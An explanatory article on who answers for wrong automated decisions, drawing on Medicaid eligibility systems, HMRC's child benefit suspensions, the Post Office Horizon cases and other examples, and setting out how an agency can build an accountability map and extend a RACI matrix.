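When a government hires a company to build its software, only the company may know how the software works. Many US states have hired the consultancy Deloitte to build or run systems that determine who is eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that Deloitte had such contracts in 25 states, worth at least US$6 billion.

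Federal and state officials write the eligibility rules, and the company's programmers turn them into code, which involves further choices. If a rule counts the income of a "household", for example, the programmers have to decide how the system should group people whose records disagree about where they live. A caseworker who notices that the system has put a child in the wrong household may be able to correct that record. To prevent the same mistake for other children, someone has to request a change to the code, the state has to approve it and usually pay for it, and the company has to make it. Each can be waiting for another while the system keeps denying coverage.

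Tennessee introduced its Medicaid eligibility system in 2019. The next year, people who had lost coverage sued the head of the state's Medicaid agency, not Deloitte, the contractor that had written the code. In August 2024 a federal judge, Waverly Crenshaw, ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the law against disability discrimination. He found that the system had failed to load relevant data, assigned people to the wrong households and reached wrong conclusions about who was eligible. Using a contractor did not relieve the state of responsibility, because federal law makes the state's Medicaid agency responsible for eligibility decisions.

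This gave the claimants a defendant but didn't settle how much of the fault was Deloitte's. In January 2024, the National Health Law Program and two other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Deloitte itself over errors in the Texas system that they said had caused eligible people to lose their coverage. Their complaint is an accusation, and the Tennessee judgment can't prove it because it concerned a different state's system.

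Finding who is responsible takes longer when more suppliers are involved. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, argues that several organisations, linked by flows of data, often produce an automated result together. An organisation may know its own supplier but not the supplier's suppliers, and outsiders know even less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively few of the actual relationships between these organisations.

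*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why the organisation at the end of the supply chain may not learn about a risk. A supplier may know about the risk and keep quiet, probably to protect commercial secrets, or may have created it without realising. The risk may also come from combining two products that each work well alone, and appear only when the customer starts using them together. If the benefits agency buys one program that totals wages by calendar month and another that stops payments above a limit, neither supplier has made an obvious mistake. The mother loses her benefit because the agency connected the programs without considering early paydays.

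The paper proposes keeping the customer responsible but also holding suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is fairer than holding only the customer responsible, but the mother could wait a long time while lawyers argued over four criteria for each company. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms. The party best placed to prevent the harm would then have to compensate the victim, and no one would need to prove fault. The mother would get her money sooner, but someone would still have to explain the error.

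### Whether some arrangements make accountability impossible

The problem of many hands suggests that enough investigation would find the person responsible. Cooper and colleagues take this view of models built from other people's components, and describe tracing the harm as a solvable technical challenge. Nguyen and colleagues disagree because they think some arrangements include no one who could answer for the harm.

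To find these arrangements, the researchers searched a database of academic papers in March 2026 and narrowed 472 results, plus papers found through citations, to 15. They sorted 315 passages from those papers by the condition each described. Then they did the same with 248 paragraphs from interviews with 27 professionals: 13 in technical jobs, 7 in legal jobs and 7 working on the social side of AI. This produced 20 themes in nine categories.

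| Category | Themes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | 4 | Responsibility spread within and between organisations, or avoided by powerful ones |
| Sanction incapacity | 3 | An actor that nobody can sue or punish |
| Regulatory gap | 2 | Unclear rules, or staff who don't know the rules exist |
| Systemic ambiguity | 2 | Results that nobody can explain or trace |
| Moral incapacity | 1 | A system that cannot understand blame |
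| Temporal rationalization | 2 | Decisions too fast to oversee, and oversight that decays over time |
| Accountability displacement | 4 | Blame shifted to others, and formal responsibility without authority |
| Ideological rationalization | 1 | Claims that AI is inevitable or too complex to govern |
| Economic-driven prioritization | 1 | Profit and speed placed above accountability |

Nguyen and colleagues also found eight links between categories. For instance, each boundary between organisations adds trade secrets and missing documents, which make a result harder to trace and therefore easier to blame on someone else.

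The list is useful for deciding what to look for, but it can't show how common the conditions are. The interviews came from a broader project and did not specifically ask about them. One researcher coded all the transcripts, though the others reviewed the categories. Three passages were enough to establish a link. Formal responsibility without authority, which resembles the aged care assessors' situation, rests on only six passages. The team turned the themes into 20 diagnostic questions, tried them on only one system, the AI agent OpenClaw, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. They acknowledge that it may be an extreme case. Without a result for a well-run system, it is hard to know whether the questions can distinguish good arrangements from bad ones.

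Nguyen and colleagues explain how organisations benefit from such conditions using the idea of an *accountability sink*, from Dan Davies's 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*. They describe it as a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, whose structure prevents anyone from identifying who should be held responsible. The benefits agency's helpline works this way if the adviser cannot pass the mother's complaint to the people who wrote the rule. Managers can strengthen this effect by presenting the software as objective.

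An organisation can create an accountability sink by accident, although Nguyen and colleagues say that these sinks are designed to absorb blame. The Australian policy staff and lawyers who relied on each other to check the Targeted Compliance Framework apparently had no plan to create one. An auditor can therefore look for a sink without proving bad motives, by calling the helpline with a test complaint and seeing whether it ever reaches someone with the power to change the rule.

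The claim that some arrangements rule out accountability is much weaker if people can change those arrangements. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation can fix some of the conditions that prevent accountability with existing measures, such as clearly allocating responsibility among its staff. Most of the others would need new rules, different liability laws or different incentives, which the people who benefit from the current arrangement will resist. Only a few are beyond reform, because nothing can make software feel punishment or remorse. Even in those cases, Nguyen and colleagues accept that the law can make a person or company liable regardless of fault.

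The software itself cannot be held accountable, but none of the families in these cases needed it to be. The Dutch parents needed the tax office to cancel their debts, and the Tennessee claimants needed the state to restore their insurance. The framework's warning against asking people to try harder inside a bad arrangement is still right. A helpline adviser with no power to restart payments will not help the mother by being more conscientious.

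When an arrangement leaves no one responsible for a harm, somebody usually had the power to avoid that arrangement. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses the example of a paper submitted to a conference. If a reviewer neglects the paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned a reviewer, the chair of the selection committee is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call *second-order responsibility*. If the chair falls ill and nobody replaces her, the search for a responsible person moves up another level. They prove that when n people act once each in a fixed order, and some combination of their choices would have prevented the harm, the search finds someone within n levels.

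In the agency that requires two signatures to restart a payment, nobody is directly responsible when the caseworker refuses. But she is responsible at the second level, because if she had agreed, the manager would have had to answer for his decision. If the analysis includes the official who introduced the rule, she is another candidate for responsibility, since she could have let the manager decide alone. The theorem is simpler than real organisations, where people act more than once and often don't know what others have done. The official may also have retired years before the mother's payment stopped. Her successor did not introduce the rule but can abolish it, and once she learns what it does to families, she has to answer for keeping it.

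## Why wrong decisions go unchallenged and uncorrected

People can still correct a wrong decision after it takes effect. The person affected first has to receive a notice, understand the reason for the decision, reach somebody who can help and, often, appeal. An official then has to restore what that person lost, and somebody has to realise that the same fault is affecting other people. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for about 14,400 families who were entitled to it. Official records show what happened at most of these steps in that case.

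### How flight records stopped child benefit

A parent in the UK can claim child benefit for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so HMRC often doesn't learn that a family has moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the public spending watchdog, HMRC asked the Home Office to match its claimants against airline records. The Home Office returned the names of people who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

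Airlines collect these records before a flight, so they include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry or train appeared never to have returned. In Northern Ireland, people could fly from a local airport, return through Dublin and drive home across a border where nobody recorded their return.

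The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data alone could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records that employers send to HMRC for signs that each claimant still had a job in the UK. This check cleared 527 of 4,183 cases. HMRC suspended payments in the other 3,656 and eventually found 61 per cent of those claimants ineligible.

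When HMRC expanded the scheme, it moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end, because experienced staff were not available in time and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. No single senior person at HMRC was accountable for the scheme. HMRC also noticed only after the rollout had begun that the Home Office was searching five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. As a result, HMRC questioned some claims for children born after the supposed absence.

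Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. It told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made each suspension. But the remaining upfront checks covered matters such as whether the claimant had died or was already under investigation, so staff who followed the procedure had little evidence about where a family lived except the travel match.

### What the families had to prove

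HMRC suspended the payment as soon as it opened an enquiry, then wrote to ask for evidence. Families had a month to respond, and HMRC ended the claims of those who didn't. Advice groups later told HMRC that a month was tight because its letters could take weeks to arrive.

Parents whose records showed a trip to a country in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. HMRC believes these parents were the majority but could not say how many. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists. HMRC also asked claimants for return tickets, bank statements and letters from a school and a GP. A return ticket is little use to a parent who never left. One adviser suggested that HMRC simply ask people whether they had taken the trip.

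Families could phone HMRC, which had handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout by February 2026. But callers could not confirm their eligibility without sending documents until late October. HMRC then set up a dedicated team for the calls, apologised and gave people four more weeks to respond.

Restoring the PAYE check in October cleared 5,327 families, about 37 per cent of the eligible families whose payments HMRC had suspended. By mid-November, HMRC had automatically reinstated the cleared families' payments. The check could not have cleared most of the rest, because PAYE records don't cover people who are self-employed or out of work. Even the pilot, which had a more thorough PAYE check, suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. Asking for evidence before stopping payments would have protected many more families than the check.

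### How the official figures changed

In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71 per cent. HMRC later withdrew that figure. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that the count had wrongly included cases HMRC assessed but never opened. The latest figures come from HMRC chief executive Marks's letter to Parliament (2026).

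| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | about 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | about 100 |

HMRC had therefore suspended payments to an eligible family in about 61 per cent of the cases it had closed. The National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower count of "over 8000" eligible claimants. That number apparently omits the 5,327 families cleared by the PAYE check, although HMRC had stopped their payments too.

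Even the July figures are uncertain. HMRC counts people who never replied as ineligible, and some of them may live in the UK and have missed the letter. In the pilot, claimants overturned about 14 per cent of ineligibility findings on appeal, according to The Detail. But HMRC accepted some claimants' word by telephone, so it may have restored payments to a few people who had moved abroad.

### How long the error took to reach someone who could fix it

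HMRC staff took 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 2,798 in the week of 20 October. Each caller knew about only one family, so someone at HMRC had to notice that many callers had the same problem. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, that HMRC already had a way for compliance teams to pass on weekly feedback. In another answer, Tomlinson said that HMRC became aware in mid-October of the effect of dropping the PAYE check. Yet in the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped suspending new claims at the end of the month, after journalists and MPs had also raised the problem.

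HMRC measured how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but it had no targets for how claimants fared. It could not calculate how long families waited on average for their payments to resume. It cited a low number of complaints, and the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people by April 2026, as evidence about claimants' experience. Neither is good evidence, because the complaints figure covered all of HMRC's child benefit investigations and people received compensation only if they could show financial loss or distress.

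HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the PAYE check at the beginning and ferry and rail records added. Families now have a month to respond before their payments stop. By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share could change a lot. In the first rollout, it rose from 8 per cent in December to 41 per cent in February, probably because eligible families had replied sooner.

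The scheme had a legitimate purpose, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. HMRC also had a reason to think it acceptable to suspend payments first, since the pilot had found a higher share of ineligible claims than its other child benefit investigations. But a check that is right 61 per cent of the time still stops payments to many eligible families, and HMRC had described the effect on them as a "small additional administrational burden".

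### What successful appeals reveal about everyone else

Appeal statistics can at least set limits on how many decisions were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, the US programme in which UnitedHealth used nH Predict, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023, according to KFF's analysis of federal data. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7 per cent of those appealed. These figures cover denials by people as well as by software.

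Like the 90 per cent figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the 81.7 per cent covers only denials that people appealed. Suppose, using round figures, that patients appeal 12 per cent of denials and win 80 per cent of the appeals. Suppose also that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. Out of 1,000 denials:

| What happened | Denials | Fewest that could be wrong | Most that could be wrong |
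|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Appealed and upheld | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Never appealed | 880 | 0 | 880 |
| Total | 1,000 | 96 | 976 |

The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.6 to 97.6 per cent. KFF's exact percentages give almost the same range, 9.6 to 97.9 per cent. Even the lower limit would mean about 300,000 wrong denials in a year. In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal, *o* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the error rate among denials that nobody appeals, the overall error rate is

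e = ao + (1 − a)u

The appeal statistics give *a* and *o*, but not *u*. If people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, *u* is lower than 80 per cent. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or pay for the treatment themselves.

An insurer or regulator could estimate *u* by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of unappealed denials. If the doctors reviewed 400 and found 80 wrong, the estimated error rate among all unappealed denials would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 24 per cent. Putting those values into the formula would narrow the overall error rate to between about 24 and 31 per cent. HMRC could do something similar by tracing a random sample of the claimants who never replied.

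The doctors reviewing the denials would have to decide what counts as wrong. An insurer may refuse a request because a form is missing, then approve it on appeal when the form arrives. That denial was correct on the evidence the insurer had, although the patient needed the treatment all along. The doctors should therefore be able to request missing records, and should record whether the insurer misjudged the evidence or never obtained it. The calculation also treats upheld denials as correct, which favors the insurer because the insurer decides the first appeal itself.

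### When a computer's letter is not a decision

Some people struggle to appeal because the law doesn't recognise what they received as a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered a letter to a man who owed tax and interest. A tax official had entered some details into a template, and software had produced the letter. Under its terms, the tax office would accept A$839,115, including interest, if he paid by the end of January 2015. He paid on time, but the tax office later told him that the sum covered only the tax and that he still owed the interest.

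Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process, in which someone reaches a conclusion, and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody at the tax office had made up their mind to waive the interest, so the man had no decision to rely on.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the law had to take account of automated systems that make complex decisions without a human mental process, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that looked like a decision to the person who received it. His point about fairness was strong, because the taxpayer could see only the letter, while the tax office controlled the template and could have had someone read the letter before sending it.

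The majority's reasoning could also hinder a court challenge by someone whose benefit stopped overnight, because the main Australian statute for challenging federal officials applies to "decisions". She might still win by arguing that, without a decision, the agency had no legal basis for stopping her payment. Parliament can avoid the problem by legislating that a computer's output counts as an official's decision, as it has for social security. People can then appeal, even though no official has considered their case.

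### The English presumption that computers work

A person who gets to court may have to show that the computer was wrong. English law once required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was impractical and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by incorrect data. The courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

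The presumption that a computer is working correctly is dangerous when only one side of a dispute can inspect it, though it is convenient when nobody has reason to doubt the machine. The Post Office required sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, to make up any shortfall shown by its accounting system, Horizon. Bugs could make Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of those prosecutions itself.

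To challenge Horizon, a sub-postmaster needed technical records that the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled. Seema Misra told a jury in 2010 that the system was at fault, but the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many sub-postmasters also recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having problems, which made it harder to realise that other branches had the same false shortfalls. Hundreds eventually sued together, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

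In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew about the problems. Abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly would not have been enough to prevent the convictions, because an organisation that hides its error logs can still make its software look reliable. But if prosecutors had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable, they would have had a reason to ask for the logs.

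Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption. It focused on evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, because it wanted to avoid making prosecutors prove the reliability of every device behind a text message or photograph.

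### Closed accounts and nobody to call

Customers of online platforms may not even have a helpline. In 2025 BBC News reported that Meta had banned Instagram users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Meta restored three of the accounts after the BBC raised them with its press office. Meta therefore had staff who could correct the mistakes, but these users needed a journalist to reach them.

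Human review doesn't always correct a wrong decision. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin so that a doctor could examine an infection. Google's software flagged the photographs as possible child abuse, a human moderator reviewed them, and Google closed the account. The father lost his email, his family photographs and his mobile phone number.

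The police investigated the father and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not tell him by phone or email, because Google had closed both. When the father eventually obtained the police report, he asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but the investigator said the father would have to do that himself. He sent Google the report with another appeal, but Google still refused to restore his account.

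## How to map each output to an accountable person

When the mother rang about her stopped benefit, the adviser could not tell her who had made the decision. An *accountability map* is a record of who answers for each kind of output, who reviews it and who handles challenges to it. If the agency had kept one, the adviser could have looked up the "not entitled" mark and found those three names.

Accountability mapping is a loose name for a family of practices, and there seems to be no single standard for it. *B1 — Accountability Gaps*, a page of online notes on AI risk, uses the name for matching each AI system to the executive whom financial law holds accountable. The newsletter article *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* uses "accountability map" for a document a company keeps about its riskiest systems. Other people draw diagrams, sign contracts or fill in tables for much the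 same purpose. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for software built on large language models, sorts the mechanisms into four families and concludes that none of them is enough alone. An agency can combine parts of several methods into one procedure.

### Listing the outputs

The agency starts by listing every kind of output that can affect a person. It should list outputs rather than systems because one program can produce several, and different people may need to answer for each. For example, the software that marked the mother's claim might also reduce payments, raise debts and write letters.

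A register of AI systems would be a poor starting point because an official could, in good faith, have left out Robodebt, MiDAS and the Australian aged care tool. Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS used machine learning, and the department that runs the aged care tool insists that it isn't artificial intelligence.

The list also needs to cover outputs the system fails to produce. Porter and colleagues count these *omissions* alongside an AI system's decisions and physical actions, and the same idea works for simpler software. A claim that sits unprocessed for six months leaves a family without money, but it won't appear in any list of results.

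An agency with hundreds of outputs has to decide which ones need a full map. *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* suggests asking how serious a wrong output would be and how easily someone could undo it. A system that makes real decisions gets a full map, a written incident plan and a quarterly review. One that only advises a person gets a named owner, agreed thresholds and monitoring, provided that person really oversees it.

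That condition is easy to get wrong. The Dutch tax office's risk model only chose files for officials to examine, so it would probably have received the lighter treatment. An agency should use the lighter treatment only after it has evidence that its reviewers reject bad advice.

### Tracing an output back to human choices

Next, the mapper works backwards from the effect on the person. The mother's payment stopped because a program acted on the mark. The mark came from comparing her monthly total with the limit, the total came from adding up wages by calendar month, and the dates came from her employer. At each step, the mapper asks who chose to do it this way. The choice is usually about a rule, a data source, a threshold, a purchase or a release.

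| Choice behind the stopped payment | Who made it | Who can change it now |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: income above the limit ends entitlement | Policy team | Policy team, with the minister's approval |
| Data: use the date on which the employer paid the wages | Data manager | Data manager |
| Rule: add up wages by calendar month | Supplier's programmer | Supplier, if the agency orders the change |
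| Rule: stop the payment before contacting the family | Operations manager | Operations manager |
| Purchase: accept the software without testing early paydays | Contract manager | Contract manager, by adding the test |
| Release: use this version in the overnight batch | Operations manager | Operations manager, by restoring the old version |

The third row is the most useful discovery. How to define a month's income is a policy question, but a programmer decided it because the policy team had not. Documents may not reveal a choice like this. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) describes how a company can audit its own AI systems and recommends interviewing the people who built them. It also warns that local decisions can each be correct in their own setting and still cause trouble in combination.

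A trace can also reveal what a supplier's paperwork leaves out. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) traced how information moved through a recruitment tool and compared this with the supplier's risk assessment. The supplier had concentrated on the model's accuracy and fairness and said less about how its scores combined with human judgement in the final decision. The supplier's tests and risk controls did not fully address automation bias or the cases that people scored as a fallback. The trace helped identify responsibilities that nobody had clearly assigned, and suggested that some of the remaining risks might fall on the employer using the tool.

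A name alone explains little about a purchase or a release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which is about companies developing the most advanced AI, proposes that a company start a fuller record before it acts on a decision. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop it, and what happened afterwards. It would also name anyone who overrode a warning. Only an outside supervisor would receive the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished. A record like this for Robodebt would have had to include the social services department's objections to averaging, which the proposal to Cabinet left out.

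### Choosing the accountable person

The accountable person should be the most junior person with authority over all the choices in the trace. At the benefits agency, the policy, data, operations and contract managers all report to the head of child benefit, and each could correct only part of the problem. The minister could order all of it corrected but would know too little about how the software counts wages. The head of child benefit can't raise the income limit herself, but she can hold back a batch while she asks the minister to raise it.

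Sometimes no single person has authority over both a system and the policy and law behind it. The department that ran Robodebt was not responsible for its policy or legal basis, so nobody below the two ministers had that authority. In such cases, the organisations have to give somebody the authority or accept that the accountable person is very senior.

A committee can set the rules, but someone has to be available to explain them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a council with decision-making power and one officer from whom a regulator can request the policies. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* tells organisations to define the competencies and authority each accountable person needs.

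Porter and colleagues offer four tests of whether a role is fair. The organisation should describe it clearly, it should suit the context, the person should be able to perform it with the support available, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. A role given to a head of child benefit would fail the last test if her bonus depended on how many claims the agency closed.

### Naming the reviewer and someone to handle challenges

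The map records who the reviewer is and what she may change. In the mother's case, a caseworker may assign wages to the month they were for and keep the payment running, but she may not ignore the income limit. The Australian Government's *11. Accountability*, guidance for agencies assessing their use of AI, suggests settling these points early. The agency considers during design whether the decision-maker will be able to override the system, and during operation what information she needs and what record she will keep of her reasoning. The agency should check for the override again just before launch, because the aged care tool was designed with one but went live without it.

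An appeal should go to someone other than the reviewer who made the decision, so that she isn't judging her own decision. The head of child benefit shouldn't hear it either, because it may be about a rule she is responsible for. A small office might exchange appeals with another office.

The *AI Accountability Matrix*, a template from an open online project, divides a challenge into five steps, each with an owner and a target time: intake, triage, review, decision and feedback. After the agency paid the mother, the feedback step would lead it to change the rule. The person handling the challenge also needs the power to reverse the result. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for Canadian organisations, requires human review with that power only for systems in its two higher-impact levels. Systems in the lowest level get a complaints process. If the agency put child benefit in that level,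 the mother could complain but might not get her payment restarted.

### Checking authority and capacity

The agency then checks that each person on the map can do the tasks assigned to them. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that anyone who approves a decision must know what is uncertain and have a real opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action.

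The paper also says that an executive could not feasibly reconstruct everything a model did, and that doing so might not be informative. Capacity therefore means something different for each role. The caseworker needs the wage records and 12 minutes. The head of child benefit needs to understand the monthly count, see the results of sampled claims and hear when many callers have the same complaint.

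Safety engineers can find weak points in a chemical plant by having a group go through the process and apply standard prompts, such as "too much" or "lack of", to each part. *What's my role?*, by a University of York team that shares members with Porter's, adapts this technique to responsibilities. Its prompts include *missing*, *misassigned*, *overloaded*, *duplicated* and *late*.

At the benefits agency, a group might find that there is no check for early paydays and that the agency doesn't send the letter to the family until after the payment has stopped, which is too late. If the group asks whether appeals officers are overloaded, it might learn that one person handles challenges for the whole country.

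The York team also found how this exercise can go wrong when they applied it to a tool they were developing to predict complications in people with type 2 diabetes. For several possible errors, their remedy was for the clinician to study the tool's explanation, talk to the patient or rely on her own expertise. They realised that these tasks might overload her and lengthen consultations, and that she might take the blame for problems other people had introduced. The benefits agency would repeat this mistake if it filled every gap with "the caseworker will check", because the extra checks would soon take more than her 12 minutes.

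### Planning for handover and absence

A map goes out of date when somebody changes jobs. The agency should therefore attach each duty to a post, record who held the post and on what dates, and name a deputy with the same powers. If the post is empty, the duty passes to the manager who could fill it, which gives her a reason to fill it quickly.

A person leaving the post should give her successor a written list of the rule's known faults, so that the successor can't later claim the rule seemed to work when she took over.

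The map needs updating when the system changes, as well as when staff change. A map drawn up at the start of HMRC's child benefit pilot would have been wrong from the day HMRC moved the employment check to the end of the process. *11. Accountability* asks agencies to decide what assessment and testing a change of use requires. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends allocating accountability before a system goes into use instead of reconstructing it after an incident.

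### The finished map for the stopped benefit

The agency's entry for the "not entitled" mark might look like this.

| Person | Answers for | May change | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of child benefit (accountable person) | Whether the agency was right to stop the payment | Hold back a batch, suspend the rule, order new code | Deputy head, with the same powers |
| Caseworker (reviewer) | Checking the claim before the payment stops | Assign wages to the right month; keep or restart the payment | Another caseworker |
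| Appeals officer in a separate division (challenges) | Deciding the challenge within five working days | Reverse the result and order arrears | Second appeals officer |
| Leader of the policy team | The definition of a month's income | The definition; can propose a new limit to the minister | Deputy leader |
| Supplier's product manager | Code that matches the definition; reporting known faults | The code, with the agency's approval | Duty manager named in the contract |
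| Data manager | Loading wages and dates correctly | Wrong or missing records | Deputy data manager |
| Operations manager | Running the approved version | The timing of the batch and the version it uses | Duty manager |
| Helpline adviser | Passing on the challenge the same day | Nothing on the claim | Helpline supervisor |

Only the head of child benefit is accountable for the result, and she remains accountable for a wrong one even if the others all did as she asked. They are accountable for their own parts.

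The supplier's row on the map depends on the contract. *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), from Australia's National AI Centre (NAIC), advises organisations to make clear who is responsible for each part of the supply chain, so that they know whom to talk to when something goes wrong. The agency can put the name of the supplier's product manager on its map, but she has no duty to explain the code or fix it by a certain date unless the contract says so. *LAAF* gives an example of dividing the documents in which the supplier is accountable for the description of its model and the organisation using the model is accountable for the record of an incident.

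The mother's letter should tell her the appeals officer's post and direct number and what the officer can change, rather than include the whole table.

### Testing the map on real cases

Before relying on the map, the agency should try it on old cases, including some that went badly. In the mother's case, the adviser finds the entry and sends her challenge to the appeals officer, who assigns the second March payday to April and restarts the payment. He also tells the head of child benefit, who holds back the next batch and has her staff search for other claims with two paydays in a month. The policy team then rewrites the definition, and the supplier changes the code.

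Any handover in that sequence could fail. The supplier may say the change is outside the contract, or the policy team may think calendar months are the programmers' responsibility. A tester should therefore send trial challenges through the helpline, including one while the appeals officer is on leave.

Testing the map on old cases has a weakness, because everyone knows how they ended. *What's my role?* includes a model of a 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The model connects the safety driver's inattention to poor risk analysis, limited monitoring of drivers and a late warning from the car. The researchers built it from the accident reports and acknowledge that they already knew what had gone wrong. The agency could get a fairer test by drawing the map from half of its old cases and trying it on the other half.

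### The RACI matrix and its weakness

Many organisations already have a RACI matrix, which is similar to such a map. Its rows usually list tasks, its columns list people or teams, and the letter in each cell shows whether that person or team is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. According to *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025), most methods that attribute responsibility by role developed from the RACI matrix.

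*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) defines the four roles. The responsible person completes the task and can share it with others. The accountable person answers for the task, and there can be only one. Consulted people take part in a two-way discussion before the decision, and informed people hear about it afterwards. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) adds that the accountable person has "yes or no authority" over the activity.

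Here is a matrix for the benefits agency, in which each column stands for the head of a team.

| Task | Policy | Supplier | Data | Operations | Helpline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the income rule | A, R | C | C | I | I |
| Write the code | C | A, R | C | I | – |
| Load the wage reports | – | I | A, R | I | – |
| Run the overnight batch | I | C | I | A, R | I |
| Answer calls | I | – | – | I | A, R |

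The matrix follows RACI's rules because every task has exactly one accountable person (A). But no task covers choosing the right payments to stop, so nobody is accountable when a payment is stopped by mistake.

Published examples divide accountability in the same way. *HADA* (2025) includes a RACI matrix for a tool that decides on loans. One role is accountable for setting the tool's target, another for optimising the tool to meet it and a third for approving its release, while automated services issue the decisions. An applicant wrongly refused a loan could have a complaint against any of the three. The paper presents the matrix as an illustration and leaves organisations to choose their own roles.

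An auditor who also works stage by stage may miss the problem. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) describes responsibility as specifying who is answerable for each phase of a system's life. The evidence it lists to look for includes contracts, procedure manuals and job descriptions, all of which the benefits agency could produce.

The people affected are also easy to leave out. The agency's matrix, for example, has no column for the mother. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes rewriting a RACI matrix to cover seven functions and four institutional layers, including an external one. The rewrite showed that the external layer was not accountable for or consulted on anything, although every record was ultimately meant for it.

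RACI is still a useful way to get colleagues talking. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) explains that RACI helps reconcile what a person thinks her role is, what others expect of her and what she actually does. These diverge over time, so the team has to keep revisiting the matrix. The paper also observes that such tools are not based on a sophisticated scientific literature, so an organisation should not take a completed matrix as proof that its arrangements work.

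### One owner for the whole result

The fix is to add a row for the result, "stop only the payments that should stop", and mark the head of child benefit as accountable (A) for it. The task owners keep their existing letters. She needs authority over all of them; otherwise she would be accountable for work she couldn't change.

Other writers have proposed similar roles. Frimpong, in *Artificial Intelligence on Trial*, suggests an "Ultimate AI Accountability Owner" for each system. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) would give every AI agent a unique identity and a human owner who is accountable in practice. A benefits agency would do better to assign an owner to each kind of output, since stopping a payment may involve several programs.

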